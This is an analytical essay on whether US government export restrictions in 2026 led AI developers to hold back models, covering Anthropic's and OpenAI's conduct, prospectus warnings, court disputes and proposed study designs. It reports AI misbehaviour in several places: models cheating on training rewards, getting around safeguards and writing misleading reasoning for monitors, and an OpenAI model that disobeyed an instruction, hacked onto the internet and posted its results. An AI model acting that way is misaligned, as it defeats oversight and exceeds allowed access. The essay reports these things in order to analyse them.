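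Wheeler gave no evidence for this. She didn't name a company or a model, or say that anyone at a developer had told her. Nobody else in the article made the same claim. Bruce Schneier talked about how soon other models would match Mythos and Fable. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, questioned whether the restriction would reduce risk or mainly slow defenders. Neither discussed why a competitor might delay a release.

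Wheeler mainly argued that the order was short-sighted because competitors would soon have similar models, if they didn't already. That could be true whether or not the competitors feared the government, so her remark about their motives was more an aside than a finding.

Later events support her claim about capabilities. Nine days after the article, OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6, which was reportedly about as capable as Mythos 5, so OpenAI did have such a model when Wheeler spoke. But it had been showing the model to officials for about a month, since before the order, so it was probably preparing an ordinary launch. Google missed a release it had planned for June, but this is weak evidence that it was holding back a comparable model, because it was behind its competitors at the time and less likely to have had one.

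### OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 delay

Sam Altman was in a much better position to know why OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. The general release came at about the time he had predicted in his memo to staff, so he evidently understood the process well.

OpenAI also made clear that the delay wasn't its idea. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking said the company was unhappy about it but believed that government approval would be temporary. Executives told reporters that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet and that they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers.

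OpenAI's public complaints about the officials' process are fairly good evidence that the government's request determined the timing. OpenAI had a reason to blame someone else for disappointing its customers, but it also needed the officials to agree to a wider release, so it took some risk by criticising their process in public.

They are weaker evidence of a chilling effect because OpenAI was responding to an actual request. If OpenAI really expected the approval process to be temporary, it had little reason to change its plans for future models.

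### Amodei's case for a power to block models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly asked the government to take more power over his company. He published the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 10 June, two days before the export order, according to Mint's *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world’s best AI model*. Amodei worried that existing policies were at least a year behind the technology, and promised substantial funding for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

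Amodei wanted qualified outside organisations to test frontier models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

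Amodei made this proposal before the government restricted his models, so fear of another order can't explain it. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reported the day before the order that he had also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His later objections to the lack of a fair process were consistent with that request.

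On 30 November, he published a longer set of demands in the second part of his essay on slowing the pace of AI development. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes several of the essay's five principles for federal legislation. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as employees.

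Amodei also asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic would have to wait roughly four to six times as long as it does now, but its competitors would face the same requirement.

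Competitors matter here because Anthropic has more to gain from a law if it is already slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the proposal, points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that large developers would write the rules and use them to keep out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei said much about making AI trustworthy but nothing about making regulators trustworthy.

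Le Pogam's objection about newcomers is only partly convincing. Under the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal, a small startup would be exempt, but one about to catch up with the leaders would face new costs at the worst time. In his complaint about regulators, Le Pogam overlooks the guarantees Amodei requested in June. Still, asking for guarantees is much easier than designing an agency that a president can't use against a company he dislikes.

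### The delay to Anthropic's next model

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Postponing pretraining is a more drastic restraint than a staged release because there is no finished model to use or test until later.

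Amodei said the model needed better security and alignment, meaning that its behaviour should match what people intend. He added that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. According to UA.News, Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving models' capabilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

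These changes make his explanation more plausible. A company that only wanted to look careful could have announced the delay without reassigning its engineers. Delaying also risks falling behind competitors, since Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. And Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days, so investors could have sued if he had lied about the reason. But they would have to prove that he knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is difficult when the statement is about motives.

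Fear of government restriction could still have contributed. If a foreign government stole the model, U.S. officials would have an obvious reason to impose new export controls, so better security also lowers Anthropic's risk of being restricted. But this would be a desirable effect of the threat of restriction, because such a theft could do real harm.

Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. This pause is more closely connected to the government, because in June Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it broke its commitments. Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, so the pause may partly be a way of keeping that agreement. It would have good reason to improve detection even without the agreement, because undetected misuse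 can hurt people.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay, proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Public support for a general slowdown is weak evidence about any particular release, because an executive can sincerely want the industry to slow down while doing only what competitors also do.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

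Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that includes the main risks to its business. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) described Anthropic's prospectus on 2 October, before the company made it public on 26 October.

A prospectus can be more reliable than an interview because mistakes in it are expensive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document misstates an important fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so even a careless omission could have cost it a great deal.

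Anthropic told investors that the president had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using its models, and that the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. It warned that it might lose significant revenue as a result. It also described the June export order and cautioned that the government could take similar action again. It said such measures, whatever their outcome, could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors.

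Anthropic also expected that its opinions could get it into trouble. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, quotes its warning that government bodies might "disproportionately or selectively" target it. The possible consequences included investigations, licensing restrictions and visa problems for its staff. Visa problems would be serious for the company, which won approval for 219 workers on H-1B visas for skilled foreigners between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also listed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the White House's framework for testing models before release.

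These warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers took the threat seriously, but not how likely Anthropic thought another order was, because lawyers include unlikely risks too. Suppose a company sees a 2% chance of an event that would reduce the value of its shares by $50 billion (both figures are invented). If it didn't mention the risk and the event happened, it could face an enormous lawsuit, while adding a paragraph takes little work. Its lawyers would therefore include the risk, probably in much the same words as they would use for a 50% chance.

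Anthropic's list of risks was unusually long. It filled 93 of 335 pages, or about 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But many of Anthropic's pages covered dangers other than government action, such as rogue AI and cyberattacks. SpaceX had also warned that worse relations with the government could hurt its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* explains that Anthropic went further, warning that officials' opinion of the company could also affect its private customers.

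Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the company's revenue was $35 billion in the 12 months to September, so the government's share would be less than $350 million. Losing all its federal contracts would therefore do limited direct damage. The share may be so small partly because agencies had to stop using Anthropic's models in February, but it still suggests that another export order or nervous private customers threaten the company much more than the loss of government business.

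Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly about AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' conclusion that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. This is good evidence that the government hasn't silenced Anthropic on policy, but it doesn't prove that the company is equally bold about releases, since it could keep arguing for regulation while quietly making its classifiers stricter.

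If Anthropic had withheld a major product for fear of officials, omitting this from its prospectus might have misled investors. The risks reporters described concern what the government might do to Anthropic, rather than products the company has already withheld. This is weak evidence against a large chilling effect, but a smaller change, such as dropping a benchmark result, would be too minor to disclose.

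Statements about plans can also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a training delay that applied to Anthropic alone.

A prospectus from a developer that hadn't received an order would be more useful for measuring fear of restriction. Anthropic had to describe the June order because it had already happened. If OpenAI warned its investors in similar detail about losing access to its own models, it would show that the order against Anthropic had changed how OpenAI assessed its risks.

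### The Pentagon dispute in court

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security over the dispute.

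The government has a reasonable argument for finding other suppliers, because a military that relies on one company could lose an important tool if that company changed its terms. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and promised not to depend on a single provider again. An official said "every passing day" proved the decision right. But the department could have bought from someone else without declaring Anthropic a security risk, a label that can also frighten off private customers.

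The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The two courts may have been considering different legal powers, since challenges under the Title 41 law go directly to that appeals court.

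The August ruling is limited evidence of a chilling effect. In retaliation cases, federal courts usually ask whether the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, so a company can win without showing that it stopped speaking. Anthropic continued to criticise the government's policies and released its most capable models yet in April and June.

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court brief, warning that the government's action would chill open debate in their field about the risks and benefits of AI. Their support is credible because their employers could gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But they were predicting less open discussion, not delays to models. They were also willing to sign a public court document, so they are unlikely to be typical of the employees the government had frightened most.

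Anthropic's choice of which actions to fight may be more revealing than the rulings. It sued over the designation but negotiated over the June order. Because the government provides little of its revenue, Anthropic could wait out a long lawsuit over federal contracts. In June, its best models were unavailable everywhere, and officials could restore them much faster than a court could. Congress had also removed the usual route for challenging export decisions. Whether a developer fights or cooperates in a given dispute may therefore depend on how soon it needs something from officials.

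The customer lawsuit over the June order probably left the court little to decide, because Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion LegalTech sued. The suit shows that customers may fight a restriction when a developer prefers to negotiate. But Legion was complaining about a model it could no longer use, so its case is evidence of how the order harmed customers, not of whether other developers became more cautious.

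### Employees who want models held back

Some of the strongest pressure to withhold models comes from the people who build them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described debates about models far more capable than anything the two companies have released. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones.

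The sources' reasons are technical. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. This makes test results less reliable evidence that a model is safe.

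If these employees are right, withholding the models prevents harm and isn't a chilling effect. They said the main disagreement was between researchers who want more caution and executives who they fear will put profits first. If companies were holding models back mainly because they feared the government, executives and lawyers would more likely be the ones urging restraint.

The number of sources makes the report stronger than one anonymous complaint, and Mills describes some of them as having direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean. Employees who talk to reporters also risk their jobs. But they may be more worried than their colleagues, and some probably hoped that publicity would pressure their executives. Mills was reporting on a safety debate, so sources had less reason to mention the government. Researchers who test models may not know what their company's lawyers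 have discussed with Commerce.

An OpenAI spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back for safety even if that hurt it, and cited the pretraining delay, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, because unreleased models carried it out. Some people in the industry would keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Outsiders would then have much less opportunity to test the models directly, even without any government threat to restrict releases.

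## How to tell a chilling effect from other reasons to withhold

A developer's researchers may want to keep a model internal because it cheats on tests, while its lawyers want the same thing because of export controls. Customers notice nothing whichever group persuades the chief executive, because they never knew the model existed.

Four such models appeared in November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three of them since July, and the fourth dated from 2022. METR received only codenames, which differ from Anthropic's own, so outsiders can't easily match the models with rumours from other sources.

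Government pressure can be just as hard to trace, because officials can make requests by phone. The export order arrived in a letter, but nobody has published a record of the calls between Anthropic and the government on 12 June, and the two sides still disagree about what happened on them.

Officials and developers also have reasons to describe pressure as cooperation. Officials don't want to appear to be licensing models, which President Trump's executive order disclaims. Developers need officials' goodwill for their next release. In June, OpenAI called the limit on GPT-5.6 "the strongest path to broader availability". But TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes a blunter comment by Sam Altman on X: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A company in a weaker position might have published only the first statement.

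### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

Researchers have recently begun to measure the gap between the models a company uses and the ones it sells. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue instead that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

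*If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post by Brinton, uses METR's chart to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its publicly available ones on each day from late February to late September. The average lead was about 5 points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was offline raises the average to 5.4. This is one person's reading of a chart, but it suggests that the June order did not cause most of the gap.

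Long gaps before release are also much older than the order. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Redwood thinks companies now release models soon after they finish training and testing them, because competition has increased. Mythos Preview partly supports this. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. But Anthropic finished another model in July that was still unreleased when METR published its report in November.

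In June, the AI commentator Andrew Curran predicted that government approval would steadily widen the gap between the models developers have and those the public can use, because the limits slowed releases but not training. thezvi quotes Curran in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* but expects the public to be a fixed amount of time behind.

The same release delay leaves the public further behind in ability when progress is faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's best model improves by 12 points a year and reaches the public two months late, which puts the public 2 points behind. If progress doubles to 24 points a year, the same two months put the public 4 points behind, although the company hasn't become any more cautious. A study of chilling effects should therefore measure the delay in days.

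In August, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, blamed politics for the gap. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”* summarises his claims that Anthropic had finished a model called Metis in February and still not released it, and that companies were adding overly aggressive classifiers to placate regulators. The summary gives no evidence for either claim. Patel also said OpenAI was slow to release its next model, but OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two weeks later. If Anthropic was already withholding Metis in February, the June order can't be the original reason, though it could have prolonged the delay.

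### Six other reasons to hold back

OpenAI pulled back one of its models this year for safety reasons, without any known request from officials. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. While staff were using it under close monitoring, OpenAI noticed unwanted behaviour that its usual tests had missed. In one case, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

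**Scarce computing power.** A company may not have enough chips to serve a large model to everyone. There is less direct evidence for this, but GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists computing constraints among the causes of late releases in Europe. A company's own researchers also use a lot of capacity. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) estimates that one 36-hour research run uses 31 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), about ten times what a subscriber on a $200 monthly plan could use in that time. A shortage would explain usage limits better than it would explain limiting access to a list of vetted customers.

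Restricting a model can help its developer charge more for it. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* reported in April that Anthropic would cover the first $100 million of its partners' costs and eventually charge them five times as much as for Opus, its previous top model. A high price could also reflect the cost of running a large model. But if price were the main reason for a limit, the developer would have little reason to turn away customers willing to pay.

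Limiting a model's release makes it harder for competitors to distill it by training their own models on its answers. One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models internal partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* reported that Fable 5 blocks requests that look like distillation. But distillation probably wasn't the main reason for limiting Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave that model to Google, a direct competitor.

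A company may withhold a model that speeds up AI research because using it internally could be worth more than selling it. Of the 20 people in the interview study who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. These estimates are informal and probably too high, but a company that believes them has a reason not to give its rivals the same tool.

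Anthropic also made Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier models, at first without telling users when this happened. After researchers complained, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Its stated reason was the danger of self-improving AI, so the restriction supports the safety explanation as well as this one.

A company about to sell shares wants impressive products and no scandals. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and announced its training delay 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about this timing, but acknowledges that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. That earlier disclosure weakens the post's suspicion. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest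 problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the industry's calls for a slowdown "very suspicious", since cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She also thought the companies' safety concerns were genuine.

Loke's answer is probably true of many releases, because a company can have several motives at once. To call a limited release a chilling effect, one needs to show that the developer would have released a harmless model sooner or more widely if it had not feared the government. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the main one.

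| Explanation | Timing | First recipients | Price | After the government approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a restriction | Limit begins after a threat, without a new safety problem | Customers that officials are likely to trust | Normal | Broad launch within days or weeks |
| Safety | Limit begins after a bad test result or incident | Testers and defenders | Normal or subsidised | No broad launch until the developer fixes the problem |
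| Scarce computing power | Limit ends when new capacity opens | Anyone, with caps on use | High, or normal with rationing | No change |
| Price | Limit lasts while rivals have nothing as good | Whoever will pay most | High | No change |
| Distillation | Limit lasts until rivals catch up | Customers bound by contract, usually not rivals | Normal, or high for heavy use | Full model stays restricted; the public gets a weaker one |
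| Own research | Limit lasts until staff have a better model | Employees only | Not for sale | No change |
| Share sale | Policy changes near the sale | Well-known customers | Set to make revenue look strong | Little change until the sale is over |

The last column of the table is the most useful for separating the explanations, but it can't always distinguish between the first two rows. Government testers and the developer's own safety team often work at the same time, and if both finish in the same week, a launch soon afterwards fits both rows equally well.

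A direct request from officials also produces the pattern in the first row, as it did with GPT-5.6, so researchers would first have to rule out such a request.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer offers a new model to only 30 companies, and no official is known to have asked for the limit. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat of a restriction caused it. Officials then clear the model, and the developer opens it to everyone a week later. The analyst believes that such a quick launch had a probability of 0.6 if the threat was the cause and 0.2 if it wasn't. The new probability is

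(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

In this example, a clue three times as likely under one explanation still leaves the analyst only slightly better than undecided. If the developer had kept the limit in place after clearance, the probability of a chilling effect would have fallen to 0.12 ÷ 0.68, or about 18%.

Now suppose the developer instead says publicly that it set the limit for safety. A developer that feared officials would probably say this, and so would one that was really worried about safety. If both are equally likely to say it, the probability stays at 30%.

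A developer's admission that it held back out of fear would be much more informative. Suppose 5% of developers that held back for this reason would admit it, and 0.5% of the others would claim it falsely, perhaps to embarrass the government. An admission would then raise the probability that fear was the reason from 30% to 81%. Because admissions are so rare, the lack of one would lower the probability only to 29%.

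The result depends heavily on the 0.2 probability of a quick launch when the threat played no part. That probability might be 0.5 if developers usually finish their own safety tests at about the time officials clear a model. The analyst should then raise the probability that the threat played a part from 30% to only 34%. There are too few past cases to say whether 0.2 or 0.5 is closer to the truth.

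### Comparisons that could work

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached Britain late or not at all. GovAI used public sources to judge the causes of 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other factors.

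This design is strong because it compares the availability of the same model in different places, so a model's hacking ability can't explain why it is available in New York but not in Paris. The design would be hard to apply to the June order, because Anthropic's models went offline everywhere, leaving no country for comparison. GovAI also had to rely partly on the reasons companies chose to make public, which is a bigger problem when the pressure comes through private calls.

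Researchers could instead compare models that are good at hacking with models that aren't, before and after 12 June. They would calculate

effect = change in delay for cyber-capable models − change in delay for other models

For example, if the average delay rose from 3 days to 14 for cyber-capable models and from 2 days to 4 for the others, the estimated effect would be (14 − 3) − (4 − 2) = 9 days. Subtracting the change for the other models removes the effect of anything that slowed all releases equally, such as a shortage of chips.

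Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, which provides a second test. Delays should have shrunk after that if developers were reacting only to the order, but continued if they feared another one, since Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back.

This comparison needs a group of models that the threat didn't affect, and there may not be one. Almost every new frontier model is better at hacking than the last, and the government's threshold is classified. Developers may also limit weaker models as a precaution, as happened with the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. The comparison group would then be delayed too, and the estimate of the threat's effect would be too low.

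The small number of developers is an even bigger problem. Suppose three comparable models date from before the order and three from after, and each of the later three was delayed longer than any of the earlier three. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. That only just meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and with a single exception it would no longer do so. The evidence would be weaker still because one cautious executive can delay several models at the same company.

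Comparing American developers with Chinese ones would avoid some of these problems, but Chinese models are less capable and so less dangerous. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by four to 14 months since 2023. It would be fairer to wait until a Chinese model matches Mythos and then see how its developer releases it. That could be possible in 2027, since Mowshowitz expected in June that open models would cross that threshold within about a year. Even then, Chinese developers might behave differently for reasons unrelated to Washington, because they use cheap open models to win customers and have their own government to worry about.

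The most direct test would be to measure the time between when each developer finished a model and when it released it. If fear of a restriction delays releases, this interval should have grown after June for harmless models. The first difficulty is defining "finished". OpenAI completed the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, by Redwood's account, but the model was available internally for six months before release. A researcher who used one definition before June and the other after it would find a one-month change even if developers had not changed how long they waited.

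Developers also build some models they never intend to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes one from August, broadly similar to Mythos 5, that Anthropic didn't expect to deploy widely even among its own staff. Counting it as a delayed release would exaggerate the delays, but leaving out every unreleased model would understate them, since the models a company has held longest are often still internal. For models that a developer still plans to release, researchers could record how long each has been held so far, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

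Other events in summer 2026 complicate all three comparisons. The attack on Hugging Face in July, the voluntary framework in August and the executives' calls for a slowdown in September could each have made developers more careful. The attack is a particular problem for a study of delays, because it involved internal models and so gave companies a good safety reason to hold such models back longer.

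Researchers could look only at the five weeks between the order and OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. GPT-5.6 is the only model that a developer is known to have newly restricted in that period, and officials had requested the restriction.

### Records that would help, and who has them

A dated document from inside a company could be better evidence of a chilling effect than any of these comparisons. For example, a plan from early June might schedule a harmless model for general release in July, and an email from late June might give the export order as the reason for postponing it.

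Logs of government requests would show when officials intervened. The Commerce Department and the White House offices that handled GPT-5.6 could keep them, and so could the developers. A useful entry would include the date, the model, the official, the request and what the developer had planned before it. Requests made by phone would need entries too. It would be better for the government and the developers to keep separate logs, because researchers could then look for requests that only one side had recorded.

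Logs would let researchers rule out an actual request, but they can't directly record fear, because a developer that holds back before anyone asks won't appear in them. If a developer unexpectedly delayed a harmless model and neither log showed a request, that case would be a much better candidate for a chilling effect than GPT-5.6.

Only developers have full lists of their internal models, with the dates when they finished training each one, gave it to most staff and planned to release it. Rules about internal deployment may not lead developers to disclose these lists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that companies could leave out internal systems in everyday use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that do sensitive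 work inside a company from models the public can't use. Many models are both, but a developer could report in detail on how its staff use Claude without revealing which versions it has never released.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see such lists, and METR's November report gave outsiders approximate completion dates for three models. However, Anthropic could redact anything non-public in that report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Congress could demand an unredacted copy, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it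 subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a later, separate arrangement with better terms. Six METR employees now have office space and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, some details of model design and privileged material.

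The exception for privileged material could exclude the best evidence of whether the risk of another export order delayed a model. That evidence may be a lawyer's memo about the risk, and a company's private legal advice is usually privileged. METR may also never ask why a safe model is late, because its job is to assess how dangerous models are. Anthropic could solve both problems by letting evaluators publish a short list of delayed models with the main reason for each, without quoting any legal advice.

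Employees may know why a developer withheld something. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned this autumn and publicly criticised the company. Someone in that job would probably know if executives had removed a result from a system card to avoid alarming officials. Robinson complained that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, which is almost the opposite of a chilling effect.

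Few employees would risk their careers to reveal that an overly cautious company released a harmless model a month late, and a law that protects only those who report dangers might not cover those who did. To learn about chilling effects from employees, Congress would need to protect those who disclose government pressure as well as those who disclose safety problems.
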